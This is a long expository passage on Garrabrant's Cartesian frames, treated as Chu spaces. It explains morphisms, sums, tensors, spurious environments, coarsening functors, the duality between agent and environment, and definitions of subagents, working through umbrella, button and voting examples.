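- D's agent has three options for each point, one for each colour. One column again gives the point's name. For each link, D has one further column, which gives the option's colour if its point is at either end of the link and a blank otherwise.

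A morphism from C to D must match D's column of names with C's, because no other column of C contains names. It therefore sends each point to one of that point's own three coloured versions, and so colours the network. Each link column of D then gives the colours of two linked points, and C has a matching column only if those colours differ. So a morphism exists exactly when the network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. The frames are only moderately larger than the network, so a fast test for morphisms would give a fast test for whether such a colouring exists.

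Comparing ensurable sets is much easier. D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can if, for each row of C, some row of D contains only worlds from that row of C. We can check this quickly by comparing the rows in pairs. A morphism gives more information but takes more computation to find, although the difference hardly matters for frames small enough to write down.

### Exact outcomes and approximate likeness

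The morphism condition requires two outcomes to be the same world. Worlds are only labels in the theory, so 5.1 is as different from 5 as 1,000 is. Suppose someone resurfaces the highway in the driver's second frame, so that using it is now worth 5.1 in all weather. She has the same roads as before, including the country road, and none of them has got worse. But there is no longer a morphism from her first frame to this one, because the old highway option always gave exactly 5 and the new frame has no row of 5s. Comparing the frames by their ensurable sets fails in the same way, because she can no longer ensure {5}.

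The theory's own remedy is to describe the worlds more coarsely. *Cartesian Frames* applies a function to the world in every cell, such as one that rounds 5.1 to 5. Every existing morphism remains a morphism, because equal outcomes stay equal. *Big Toy Models* (2009) represents physical systems as Chu spaces with probabilities in the cells. It uses the same fact to replace the probabilities with a smaller set of values, for example by treating every probability strictly between 0 and 1 as "maybe".

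Coarsening can also create morphisms. In an example from the 2021 paper, a person may ask for chocolate, and there may be only oranges, only apples, or one of these fruits with chocolate.

| | oranges | apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Unlike this person, someone else might have no choice and always get an orange. There is no morphism from the orange eater's frame to this person's, because neither of this person's rows guarantees an orange. If the worlds record only enjoyment, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, this person's bottom row becomes all 2s and the orange eater's single cell becomes 2, so there is a morphism. This seems right if enjoyment is all that matters. Deleting duplicate columns then gives this person's frame the same pattern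 as the handshake example, since a 3 requires both asking for chocolate and chocolate being available.

This works well when we know which differences don't matter, but less well when we want to say that two agents are nearly alike. For example, rounding to whole numbers treats 5.4 and 5.6 as different but 5.6 and 6.4 as the same. We could instead allow the two sides of the morphism condition to differ by up to some fixed amount, say 0.1. But when we compose two such maps, their errors can add up to 0.2, so the composite may not be an allowed map. Maps with a fixed tolerance therefore don't form a category. We could fix this by attaching an error to each map and adding the errors whenever we compose, but this would make the theory more complicated.

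We could also use a weaker condition, provided that the maps satisfying it still compose. Parente mentions two categories with the same objects as Chu spaces but weaker conditions on the maps. For the driver, we might require only that the outcome in the second frame be at least as good as the corresponding outcome in the first. Her resurfaced highway would then count as an improvement. But this condition needs a ranking of the worlds, which a Cartesian frame doesn't include.

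## Reusing the operations of Chu spaces and linear logic

Morphisms compare existing frames. To describe a person with two sets of options, or a team of two people, we also need operations that build new frames from old ones. Mathematicians had already defined several of these for Chu spaces. They correspond to operations in linear logic, which has two versions of "and" and two of "or". Garrabrant adopted their definitions and symbols.

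### Choosing between two games

Let C be a frame with agent options A and environment options E, and let D be a frame over the same worlds with agent options B and environment options F. Their *sum*, C ⊕ D, has the agent options of both frames, and its environment options are the pairs (e, f) with e in E and f in F. If the agent picks a from A, the resulting world is a·e, and f makes no difference. If the agent picks b from B, the resulting world is b⋆f, and e makes no difference.

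In Garrabrant's example, Rebecca is thinking about a chess opening but could instead put her plate on the board and have lunch. Suppose that if she plays, she can attack or defend against an opponent who is strong or weak, and if she has lunch, the food is fresh or stale.

| | strong, fresh | strong, stale | weak, fresh | weak, stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attack | lose | lose | win | win |
| defend | draw | draw | draw | draw |
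| eat | good lunch | bad lunch | good lunch | bad lunch |

The rows of the two frames add up (2 + 1) and the columns multiply (2 × 2). Each column has to cover both games because Rebecca may choose either.

One morphism from C to C ⊕ D leaves A's options as they are and sends each pair (e, f) back to e, and a similar morphism goes from D to C ⊕ D. The sum's agent is therefore at least as strong as the agents of C and D. The same is true of the agents in many other frames, such as one in which Rebecca could also go home, but Garrabrant describes the sum's agent as the weakest of them. More precisely, given any morphisms from C and D to a frame X, there is exactly one morphism from C ⊕ D to X that gives them when composed with the morphisms from C and D into the sum.

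To see why, let the two morphisms into X be (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁). The new forward function must agree with g₀ on A and with g₁ on B. The new backward function must send each environment option x of X to the pair (h₀(x), h₁(x)), so there is only one candidate. It satisfies the morphism condition because, for any a in A, the resulting world depends only on the first half of the pair, and a·h₀(x) is the world that X gives for g₀(a) and x. The same argument applies to B.

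Category theorists call an object with this property a *coproduct*, and the property itself a *universal property*. The definition makes sense in any category. For example, when the objects are whole numbers and the arrows stand for ≤, the coproduct of 2 and 5 is 5, the smallest number that is at least as large as both.

A universal property determines a frame up to isomorphism, meaning up to the labels and order of its rows and columns. Suppose S and T are both coproducts of C and D. The property then gives exactly one morphism from S to T, and one from T to S, compatible with the morphisms from C and D. Their composite is a compatible morphism from S to itself. The identity on S is also compatible, and only one such morphism exists, so the composite is the identity. The same argument works for T, so the two morphisms are inverses and S and T are isomorphic.

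The definition of "weakest" needs the words "exactly one". The handshake frame and the single cell w₀ have morphisms in both directions, so requiring only that a morphism exist wouldn't distinguish them.

The universal property also explains why the sum must include every pair of environment options. If we kept only the columns "strong, fresh" and "weak, stale", there would still be morphisms from both of the original frames, but Rebecca would face fewer combinations, so she would be stronger than she needs to be.

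The sum of frames is a coproduct, so the order and grouping of several sums make no difference, and this needs no further proof. The product of frames, in which the environment chooses the game, is the dual of the sum.

### Putting two agents on a team

A team consisting of Alice and Bob chooses an option for each of them, so its agent options should be the pairs (a, b). Its environment is harder to define. Alice's frame C treats Bob as part of her environment, and Bob's frame D treats Alice as part of his. A state of the team's surroundings should therefore determine which of Alice's environment options she faces for each choice of Bob's, and the reverse. This takes two functions, h from B to E and g from A to F, and they must agree on the result:

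a·h(b) = b⋆g(a) for every a in A and b in B.

This is the condition for a morphism from C to D*, the dual of D. The *tensor* C ⊗ D is the frame whose agent options are the pairs (a, b) and whose environment options are the morphisms from C to D*. Each pair and morphism together produce the world given by both sides of the equation.

Garrabrant tests the definition on three people, Jack, Kate and Luke, who vote on whether to have a party. There are eight possible worlds, one for each combination of votes. Jack's frame has two rows for his own vote and four columns for the votes of the other two, and Kate's has the same shape. There are 16 functions in each direction, which makes 256 pairs, but only two pairs satisfy the condition, one where Luke votes for the party and one where he votes against it. The environment of Jack and Kate's team therefore consists only of Luke's vote, as it should.

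The tensor also gives a sensible result when two agents can't form a team because they overlap. In the tensor of the 2×2 umbrella frame with itself, one copy of the person can pick "umbrella" while the other picks "no umbrella". No world contains both choices, so there are no morphisms and the tensor has no columns. Garrabrant proves that this happens whenever one agent can ensure something that the other can prevent.

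Like multiplication, the tensor doesn't depend on order or grouping, and it distributes over sums. For example, if Rebecca can play chess or eat, a team of Bob and Rebecca is the same as a choice between a team of Bob and Rebecca the chess player and a team of Bob and Rebecca the eater.

Mathematicians also characterise the tensor, like the sum, by its morphisms. nLab's *tensor product* gives the general rule. For frames, this means that morphisms from C ⊗ D to a frame X correspond exactly to morphisms from C to another frame, D ⊸ X, whose agent options are the morphisms from D to X. Garrabrant thinks of D ⊸ X as X with a D-shaped hole in it, like a football team missing a player. So each way Alice and Bob can jointly fill X's role corresponds to a way Alice can fill the rest of it once Bob has a place.

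Some of the other borrowed operations were less useful. Garrabrant included one called *par*, the dual of the tensor of two frames' duals, but expected to use it rarely. Its agent has no options if anything about the world depends on something outside both agents. For example, if two people are deciding whether to carry umbrellas, the weather alone leaves the agent of their par with no options.

Garrabrant mainly reused definitions. He proved most of the basic properties himself, including the associativity of the tensor, which took a long argument. He wrote that he was leaving aside the links to larger topics in category theory because his time and his familiarity with the subject were limited, not because the links were unimportant.

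### A button that somebody else might press

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, summarised the theory in his *Alignment Newsletter* and used a smaller example. Alice and Bob can each press a button or leave it alone. The worlds record only whether the button ends up pressed (P) or not (N). Alice's frame is:

| | somebody else presses | nobody else presses |
|---|---|---|
| press | P | P |
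| don't press | P | N |

Bob's frame is identical. Together they have complete control over the button, so the team's frame should have a single column. After we delete duplicate rows, that column contains P above N.

To compute the tensor, we need every pair of functions g and h that agree on the result. There are four cases to check:

- If both press, both sides of the condition are P, so there is no restriction.
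- If Alice presses and Bob doesn't, her side is P. Bob's side must also be P, so g has to send "press" to "somebody else presses".
- If Bob presses and Alice doesn't, h has to send "press" to "somebody else presses" for the same reason.
- If neither presses, the two sides agree when g and h both send "don't press" to "nobody else presses", or both send it to "somebody else presses".

This leaves exactly two morphisms, and so two environments:

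| | nobody else presses | somebody else always presses |
|---|---|---|
| both press | P | P |
| only Alice presses | P | P |
| only Bob presses | P | P |
| neither presses | N | P |

The second column doesn't belong in the frame of a two-person team, and it changes the team's powers. The real team can prevent the button from being pressed, but the team in the tensor can't, because somebody else may press it. If we delete the duplicate rows, we get Alice's own frame with its columns swapped, so in the tensor Alice gains no power when Bob joins her.

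According to Shah, the extra column appears because Alice's frame shows that something in her environment can press the button, but not that this something is Bob. There might also be a third person, Charlie. Alice's frame would then have four columns, one for each combination of what Bob and Charlie do. Three of them would be identical, and deleting the duplicates would give the same 2×2 matrix as before. In that case the tensor's second column would be correct.

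The same two frames describe a situation with Charlie and one without him, but the correct frame for the team is different in each, so no operation that uses only the two frames, categorical or otherwise, can be correct in both. The mistake is therefore not the result of choosing the tensor. The tensor includes every way the two agents could fit into each other's environments, whether or not it makes sense in the particular situation.

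The party vote has the same problem if the worlds record only whether the party happens. Suppose it happens when a majority votes for it. The team of Jack and Kate should then face two environments, one for each of Luke's votes, but the tensor has six after we delete duplicates. The four extra environments include one in which Jack alone decides and one in which Kate alone does. Garrabrant points out that all six would be right under a stranger voting system, in which one of the three might be chosen by coin toss to decide alone.

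### Spurious environments

Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, calls such extra columns *spurious environments*. Sums can have them too. Suppose we split the person in the 2×2 umbrella frame into one agent who always carries an umbrella and one who never does. Each has a single row, with one column for rain and one for sun. Their sum is:

| | rain, rain | rain, sun | sun, rain | sun, sun |
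|---|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | ur | us | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns | nr | ns |

In the two middle columns, the weather depends on whether the person has an umbrella. The original frame did not allow this, but the sum includes every pair.

Garrabrant's remedy is to let us delete columns, provided that the result still contains both of the frames we started with. A *sub-sum* of C and D has the same agent options as C ⊕ D and some subset X of its environment options. It must satisfy two conditions:

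- keeping only the rows from A gives a frame that is biextensionally equivalent to C;
- keeping only the rows from B gives a frame that is biextensionally equivalent to D.

A *sub-tensor* likewise has the same agent options as C ⊗ D and a subset X of its environment options. To recover Alice's frame, we move Bob's choice back into the environment, so the rows are Alice's options and the columns are the pairs (b, x), with b from B and x from X. The result must be biextensionally equivalent to C, and doing the same for Bob must give a frame biextensionally equivalent to D.

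The button's tensor has two columns, so there are four subsets to check. With no columns, we can't recover Alice's frame. With only "somebody else always presses", we can't either, because every entry is P and Alice's frame contains an N. With only "nobody else presses", moving Bob's choice into the environment gives Alice one column for Bob pressing and one for Bob not pressing, which is her original frame. Keeping both columns also works, because "somebody else always presses" adds only duplicate columns. So there are two sub-tensors, the frame of the real two-person team and the full tensor.

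This removes the spurious environment only if we choose the right sub-tensor. The definition doesn't determine which one is right, because the full tensor is correct if Charlie exists. The theorist has even more to decide in the umbrella example. Any subset of the four columns is acceptable if it includes both kinds of weather in each row, and seven subsets do. One is the original umbrella frame. Another consists of the two middle columns, where the weather with an umbrella is always the opposite of the weather without one.

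Sub-sums and sub-tensors are therefore more complicated than the operations they correct. Two frames have one sum and one tensor, up to isomorphism, but may have many sub-sums and sub-tensors. To identify them, we have to construct the full sum or tensor and then check two equivalences for each subset of its columns. Sub-sums also lack the universal property that determines the sum. Shah remarks that losing information about the team makes this kind of subagent "a bit trickier" to define.

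Garrabrant nevertheless used the new definitions in *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (2020) to distinguish agents with fewer options from agents with less refined ones. The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* leaves out sums, tensors and their restricted versions, and describes a team with a single function from three sets to the worlds. For Alice and Bob, the sets would be Alice's options, Bob's options and the options of everything else. In the button example, the third set has one element if there is no Charlie and two if there is. Grouping the three sets in different ways gives Alice's frame, Bob's frame and the team's frame.

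The theorist has to supply this function, but choosing the right sub-tensor takes the same knowledge of the situation. The function seems simpler for building a team, and it doesn't require categories. The tensor is more useful when we know only the two agents' frames and want to find every environment their team might face.

### From detailed worlds to coarse ones

If the worlds in the button example also recorded who pressed the button, the tensor would give the right answer. Let AB be the world in which both press, A and B the worlds in which only Alice or only Bob does, and ∅ the world in which neither does. Alice's frame becomes:

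| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| press | AB | A |
| don't press | B | ∅ |

Bob's frame is the transpose of this matrix, so its dual is Alice's frame. Since the four entries are different, the only morphism from this frame to itself is the identity. The tensor has one column, containing AB, A, B and ∅. If we replace the first three with P and the last with N, we get the frame of the real team.

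Replacing worlds in this way is an example of a functor. Let p be a function from a detailed set of worlds W to a coarser set V. For each frame over W, Garrabrant defines a frame over V with the same agent and environment options, in which agent option a and environment option e produce the world p(a·e). This functor, which he writes as p°, goes from Chu(W) to Chu(V) and leaves the two functions that make up each morphism unchanged.

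The effects of coarsening can be surprising. In the 2×2 umbrella frame, the person can't observe rain. Suppose we record only the weather, so that p sends ur and nr to "rain" and us and ns to "sun":

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | rain | sun |
| no umbrella | rain | sun |

The person can now observe rain, even though they haven't learned anything about the weather. The rows for their two options have become identical, so choosing either one satisfies any rule for picking between them based on the weather.

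Garrabrant gives an example in which this happens even though the agent's choices still matter. An AI has to answer whether a number is prime, and each possible world specifies whether the number is prime, whether the answer is correct, and whether the machine runs hot. If we ignore the heat, the AI can observe whether the number is prime, because it can make its answer depend on that. If we include the heat, it can't, because working out the answer heats the machine in a way that always giving the same answer doesn't. Anything an agent can observe in a detailed description, it can also observe in any coarser description that is able to express it.

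Going from coarse worlds back to detailed ones is harder, because several detailed worlds can correspond to one coarse world. The 2021 paper explains that the environment fills in the missing detail. For the button, N can only become ∅, but P can become AB, A or B, which gives three ways to fill it in. Combining these with the two columns of Alice's coarse frame gives six columns. In some of them, Alice presses the button and the result is B, the world in which only Bob pressed it. Coarsening the six-column frame gives Alice's coarse frame again, up to duplicates, but we can't recover her original detailed frame.

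One objection to calling p° a functor is that it only composes two functions, first the one that gives the world for each pair of options, then p. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes this as composing them "in the obvious way", before Garrabrant introduces any categories. Shah also explains coarsening without mentioning functors. In his example, the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets either melt or don't. He merges the four resulting worlds into hot, neutral (the two middle cases) and cool. We can check from the matrices that in the detailed description the atmosphere can control whether sunlight is trapped, but in the coarse one it controls nothing.

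A functor maps morphisms as well as frames. Equal outcomes stay equal when we apply p, so every morphism between two frames remains a morphism between their coarse versions. If one agent is at least as strong as another in the detailed description, it therefore remains so in the coarse one. Biextensionally equivalent frames also remain equivalent, because we can define equivalence by morphisms and their composites. If we applied p only to frames and ignored the morphisms, we would have to check these facts separately.

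The functor p° preserves sums, so it makes no difference whether we coarsen two frames before or after adding them. It doesn't preserve tensors, as the button example shows. In the detailed category, there is one morphism from Alice's frame to the dual of Bob's, and p° maps it to the environment in which nobody else presses. The coarse category has a second morphism, the spurious environment, which doesn't come from any detailed one.

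If we have the detailed frames, we can find the spurious environments by checking which morphisms the functor carries over. This is a better argument for functors than the coarsening of a single matrix, because it depends on what the functor does to morphisms. Its practical value is limited, since anyone with the detailed frames can avoid the problem by taking the tensor before coarsening.

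## Treating agent and environment symmetrically

We can swap agent and environment in the morphisms between frames as well as in the frames themselves, so anything we prove about agents in general also gives us a result about environments. For example, we can get the product of two frames from the sum instead of constructing it separately.

### The category and its opposite

The opposite category of Chu(W) contains the same frames, with every morphism reversed. According to the *Cartesian Frames* slides, Chu(W) is isomorphic to this opposite category, meaning there are functors between the two that undo each other. The functor from Chu(W) to its opposite sends each frame C to its dual C* and each morphism (g, h) to (h, g).

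To prove this, let (g, h) be a morphism from C to D, where g takes C's agent options A to D's agent options B, and h takes D's environment options F to C's environment options E. In D*, the agent options are F and the environment options are B. In C*, they are E and A. The pair (h, g) therefore has the right shape for a morphism from D* to C*, with h running forward from F to E and g running backward from A to B. Transposing a matrix doesn't change the worlds in its cells, so the morphism condition for (h, g) is

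g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) for every a in A and every f in F.

This is the condition that (g, h) already satisfies, with its two sides exchanged.

The functor must also respect composition. If we follow (g₀, h₀) by (g₁, h₁), the backward function of the composite applies h₁ and then h₀. After the exchange this becomes the forward function, so the composite is (h₁, g₁) followed by (h₀, g₀), in the reversed order that the opposite category requires. Identity morphisms remain identities, and applying the functor twice restores every frame and morphism, which completes the proof.

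In the 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild remark that, for their purposes, the result amounts to saying that the transpose of a frame is a frame. This slightly understates the result, since many categories, including the category of sets and functions, aren't isomorphic to their opposites. An isomorphism between that category and its opposite would have to swap the empty set, which has exactly one function to every set, with a one-element set, which has exactly one function from every set. This is impossible because a one-element set has functions to every non-empty set, but no non-empty set has a function to the empty set.

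### What the symmetry saves

Every frame is the dual of some frame, so a theorem about all frames also holds for all duals. We can restate it in terms of the original frames by swapping "agent" and "environment" and reversing the morphisms.

If there is a morphism from C to D, D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can. Applied to the morphism from D* to C*, this means that C's environment can ensure everything that D's environment can. For example, before the driver discovers a country road, cloud guarantees a result of exactly 5, because both of her roads are worth 5 under cloud. Afterwards, it guarantees only that the result is 5 or 6.

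The 2021 paper uses the same shortcut. It defines two operations: externalising, which moves part of the agent's choice into the environment, and internalising, which moves part of the environment into the agent. It proves that externalising produces a subagent by constructing a pair of morphisms and checking them. The corresponding proof for internalising takes only a sentence, because internalising in a frame is the same as externalising in its dual.

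The symmetry also gives us the product. We define C & D as (C* ⊕ D*)*, that is, we transpose both frames, add them, and transpose the result. In the sum C* ⊕ D*, the rows are the environment options of both frames and the columns are pairs of agent options. The final transpose swaps rows and columns, so in the product the environment picks an option from either frame, and the agent must have chosen a pair (a, b), with a for use in C and b for use in D.

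Let C be the frame of a person who faces only rain, with the single column ur, nr, and D the frame of a person who faces only sun, with the single column us, ns. Their duals have one row each, and the sum of the duals is:

| | (u, u) | (u, n) | (n, u) | (n, n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | ur | ur | nr | nr |
| sun | us | ns | us | ns |

Transposing this gives a frame with four rows and two columns. The row (u, u) means always carrying the umbrella, and (n, n) means never carrying it. The row (u, n) contains ur and ns, so it is the policy of carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains, and (n, u) is the opposite policy. This is the frame of the person who can see the sky. The definition only requires the person to have an answer for each game, so knowledge of the weather did not have to be added to it.

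The universal property comes with the construction. The sum's agent is the weakest agent at least as strong as both originals, so the product's agent is the strongest agent no stronger than either. A person who can see the sky is no stronger than a person who faces only rain. The second person can ensure {ur}, but the first cannot, since it may be sunny.

Garrabrant's *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020) shows that an agent in a product can ensure exactly the sets that both original agents can ensure. In our example, the first agent can ensure a set only if it contains ur or nr, and the second only if it contains us or ns. There are three ways to meet each requirement, which gives the nine ensurable sets we counted for the 4×2 frame.

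### The all-powerful agent and the bystander

The umbrella example had two extreme cases: an all-powerful agent who also chooses the weather, and a bystander who chooses nothing. Transposing the all-powerful agent's single column gives the bystander's single row, so treating the all-powerful agent's environment as an agent gives us the bystander.

| | All-powerful agent | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
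| Controls | 14 sets (all but the empty set and W) | none |
| Observes | the empty set and W | all 16 sets |

Every agent observes the empty set and W, and neither of these two agents controls either set. For the other fourteen sets, control and observation are reversed.

If an agent observes S, every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. As long as there is at least one column of each kind, the environment can both guarantee and prevent S, so it controls S. The converse fails, so observing is not simply the dual of controlling. In the 2×2 umbrella frame, the environment controls whether it rains, but the person can't observe it because they have no row for "umbrella exactly when it rains".

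The agent also needs the full set of conditional policies, which the product supplies. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* therefore redefines observability so that an agent observes S exactly when its frame is biextensionally equivalent to a product of two frames, one with all its worlds in S and the other with none in S. Under the transposed definition, an environment observes S exactly when the frame is equivalent to a sum of two such frames. Garrabrant describes observables as "much less well-behaved than controllables", and had few further results about them at that stage.

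In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) reach a more exact reversal using different definitions and no category theory. Their agent and environment take turns, the agent emitting actions and the environment emitting observations. Each is a function from the history so far to probabilities for the next symbol, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment. An agent's *empowerment* measures how much its actions influence later observations, and its *plasticity* measures how much observations influence its later actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa.

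The equality is exact because the environment's empowerment counts only its influence on what the agent does. In a frame, however, an environment can control a fact about the world whether or not the agent can respond. An agent that always emits the same action also has no plasticity in Abel and colleagues' theory, but an agent with only one option observes everything in Garrabrant's. Abel and colleagues' result is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words.

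They do agree that influence in one direction limits influence in the other. Abel and colleagues prove an upper bound on the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same stretch of time, and illustrate it with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse receives as much new information as possible. In the last room, the lever determines the light. The rooms in between trade empowerment off against plasticity.

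### Two readings of the environment

These results don't establish whether agents and environments really are alike. Garrabrant raises the question in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, where he says taking the dual may be "doing something weird", depending on how we interpret it. We could think of an environment option as something another chooser might pick, just as the agent picks its own, or as something the agent is unsure about.

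If the environment is another agent, taking the dual means looking at the same game from the other player's side. If the environment stands for uncertainty, taking the dual swaps the "could" of "I could take my umbrella" with the "could" of "it could be raining". Garrabrant suggests that the question "What will I do?" then becomes "What game am I playing?"

He adds that, with probabilities in the theory, the dual would swap uncertainty with mixed strategies, in which an agent picks among its options at random. If the person in the 2×2 umbrella frame thinks there is a 30% chance of rain, the columns get weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If they instead decide to carry the umbrella with a probability of 30%, the rows get the same weights, and the calculations look the same. But the person can change the row weights at will, whereas the column weights should change only when they learn something about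 the weather.

In his summary of the theory, Rohin Shah notes that the symmetry lets us define an environment version of every notion about agents, but cautions that these versions may not have a good philosophical interpretation. He chose an unnatural example, the atmosphere, so that readers would focus on the formal rule, and he says that the atmosphere shouldn't be modelled as an agent.

### Is agency itself symmetric?

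The best reason to treat agent and environment alike is that the boundary between them can move. In the button example, Bob's choice is a row in his own frame and a column in Alice's. When we combine the two into a team, his choice becomes part of a row again. If rows and columns were different kinds of things, his choice would change kind whenever we redrew the boundary, even though nothing about Bob had changed. Externalising and internalising would then need rules for converting between rows and columns.

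An agent's environment may also contain other agents that are its equals in every way. Abel and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob playing poker, where each player's actions are the other's observations. Having more chips lets Alice make more bets, which gives Bob more to respond to. It would be arbitrary to describe the two players with different kinds of mathematics.

However, this argument works because Bob is an agent, and most environments are not much like Bob. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for agency, and all of them are difficult to reconcile with a free exchange of agent and environment:

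- An agent must define its own boundary. If an observer has to draw it, we need to ask what makes the observer an individual, and we face an infinite regress.
- An agent must be a source of activity, which breaks the symmetry of its interaction with the environment.
- An agent must regulate this activity according to some goal or norm.

The second condition is hard to define. The agent isn't always the side that supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and steers with small movements. Barandiaran and colleagues also doubt that statistical measures of influence can capture the asymmetry by themselves, which is a problem for theories like that of Abel and colleagues, who speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both empowerment and plasticity. But they also prove that when an agent has both in its interaction with some environment, the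 environment has both too, so if a thermostat met this standard, the room it heats would also meet it.

A similar problem appears inside Garrabrant's theory when we compare the sum with the product. The sum of an agent who always carries an umbrella and one who never does had a spurious column, in which it rains if the person has an umbrella and is sunny if they don't. This column contains ur and ns, as does the product's row for carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains. The row seems sensible because a person can look at the sky, but the weather can't look at the person, so the column seems spurious. If we replace the weather with an opponent who sees which game Rebecca has chosen, columns of this kind become sensible again. Whether the symmetry is realistic therefore depends on what is in the environment, which the matrix doesn't record.

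The mathematics also allows other readings. In *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics*, Pratt (2005) applied the duality of Chu spaces to Descartes's problem of how mind and body can affect each other when they are so different. Two things can evidently be dual in this sense without being the same kind of thing.

Garrabrant answers most of this by limiting what the theory covers. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he says that frames describe what an agent could do, not what it does or should do. Goals, beliefs and deliberation would break the symmetry, since rain has none of them, but a frame doesn't include them. In a frame, each side has only a set of ways it can be, and one from each side together determine a world. This applies equally to the rain and to Bob. The theory also doesn't compete with Barandiaran and colleagues' account of which systems are agents, because it describes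 the options of whatever we have already decided to treat as an agent.

This defence is sound, but it may not hold if the theory is extended. The 2021 paper lists a probability measure over environments as future work, which would make it possible to describe an agent as maximising expected utility. It also suggests adding a theory of utility. Transposing a frame with those additions would give an agent with probabilities over its own options and none over its environment, and the utilities would belong to the environment instead of the agent.

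## Defining a subagent by composing maps

Garrabrant took the sum, the tensor and the dual from earlier work on Chu spaces, but he had to define a subagent himself. He wanted the word to cover the relation between a part and a whole, such as a football player and a team. He also wanted it to cover the relation between an agent that has made a commitment and the same agent beforehand, since a person who has promised not to do something has fewer options. In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020), he claims that we should think of these primarily as one concept, partly because his definition is so simple. It uses only morphisms, their composition and one special frame, so it's a good test of whether category theory clarifies the idea or obscures it.

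### Every route to the world

The special frame is ⊥, whose agent picks any world in W and whose environment has only one option. Its matrix is a single column that lists every world once. C is a subagent of D if

every morphism from C to ⊥ is a morphism from C to D followed by a morphism from D to ⊥.

In category theory terms, C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ *factors through* D. Garrabrant concedes in the post that the connection with subagents probably isn't clear at a glance. In 2021 he told Filan, in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, that we can think of ⊥ as the world, because its agent just chooses a world and its environment does nothing. On this reading, C is a subagent of D if every route from C to the world passes through D.

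The backward function of a morphism from C to ⊥ sends ⊥'s only environment option to some environment option e of C. This choice determines the forward function, which must send each agent option a to the world a·e. There is therefore exactly one morphism from C to ⊥ for each column of C, and likewise for D.

Composing a morphism (g, h) from C to D with the morphism from D to ⊥ that corresponds to D's environment option f gives the morphism from C to ⊥ that corresponds to C's environment option h(f). The definition therefore means that for every environment option e of C, there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and an environment option f of D with h(f) = e. Garrabrant calls this the *covering definition* because the morphisms from C to D together cover all of C's environment options, though different options may need different morphisms.

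This condition is stricter than requiring a morphism to exist, and it settles a case that the weaker requirement left open. The handshake frame and the single cell w₀ have morphisms in both directions, but only the cell's agent is a subagent of the handshake frame's agent. The morphism that sends the cell's only agent option to a₀ covers the cell's one column. Every morphism from the handshake frame to the cell sends the cell's environment option to e₀, which leaves e₁ uncovered.

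### Alice and the button team

Alice's button frame has one column for Bob pressing and one for Bob not pressing. Every entry is P ("pressed") except the one where neither presses, which is N ("not pressed"). With duplicate rows removed, the two-person team's frame is a single column with one P and one N.

To show that Alice is a subagent of the team, we need a morphism for each of her columns:

- For the column in which Bob presses, send both of Alice's options to "pressed". Both sides of the morphism condition are then P.
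- For the column in which Bob doesn't press, send "press" to "pressed" and "don't press" to "not pressed". The two sides again agree.

Each morphism describes how the team's choice depends on Alice's, given what Bob does.

The team isn't a subagent of Alice. A morphism from the team's frame to hers would have to send both of her environment options back to the team's only one. It would also have to match the team's "not pressed" option with an option of Alice's that gives N even when Bob presses, and she has no such option. So there are no morphisms in this direction, and the team's column isn't covered.

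### A game about what the team does

Garrabrant's other definition is easier to interpret. It treats B, the set of D's agent options, as the set of worlds. Let Z be a frame over B with agent options A and environment options X. Each cell of Z contains one of D's agent options, so Z describes a game whose outcome determines what D's agent does.

If a and x lead to the choice a⋄x in this game, and f is the option from D's environment, the resulting world is (a⋄x)⋆f. This gives a frame over W, written D°(Z), whose agent options are A and whose environment options are the pairs (x, f). C is a subagent of D if C is biextensionally equivalent to D°(Z) for some Z. Garrabrant calls this the *currying definition*, after currying, which rewrites a function of two inputs as a function of one input that returns another function.

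For a goalkeeper, Z describes how the goalkeeper's choice and the teammates' choices together determine what the team does. D describes how the team's play and everything outside the team lead to a result. If the teammates can act in three ways and the outside world in four, the goalkeeper's frame has twelve columns, some of which may be duplicates.

*Cartesian Frames* uses the same construction, D°, to go from coarse worlds back to detailed ones. A team's choice is like a coarse description because it leaves something for the rest of the world to determine.

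### Why the definitions agree

The categorical and covering definitions agree because morphisms to ⊥ are just columns. It remains to connect them to the currying definition.

Suppose the covering definition holds. Let Z have C's agent options as its rows and all the morphisms from C to D as its columns, and put g(a) in the cell for a and (g, h). In D°(Z), the column for the morphism (g, h) and the environment option f has the entry

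g(a)⋆f = a·h(f)

in row a, so it is a copy of C's column h(f). Every column of D°(Z) is therefore a copy of a column of C, and the covering definition guarantees that every column of C appears. The two frames are the same up to duplicates.

Conversely, suppose we have a suitable Z. Each x in X gives a morphism from D°(Z) to D, which sends a to a⋄x and sends f back to (x, f). Every environment option of D°(Z) is such a pair, so these morphisms cover them all. C may differ from D°(Z) in its duplicates and labels, but this doesn't matter, because we can always redirect a backward function from one copy of a column to another.

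The first half of the proof constructs a Z that works, but this Z needn't be the game the agents are really playing. If we keep all four rows of the button team, from "both press" to "neither presses", there are twelve morphisms from Alice's frame to the team's, although Bob has only two options. In some of them, Alice's pressing leads the team to choose "only Bob presses". These morphisms are harmless here because they only add duplicate columns to D°(Z). But they show that satisfying the definition means only that Alice's powers could come from a place on the team, and doesn't identify that place.

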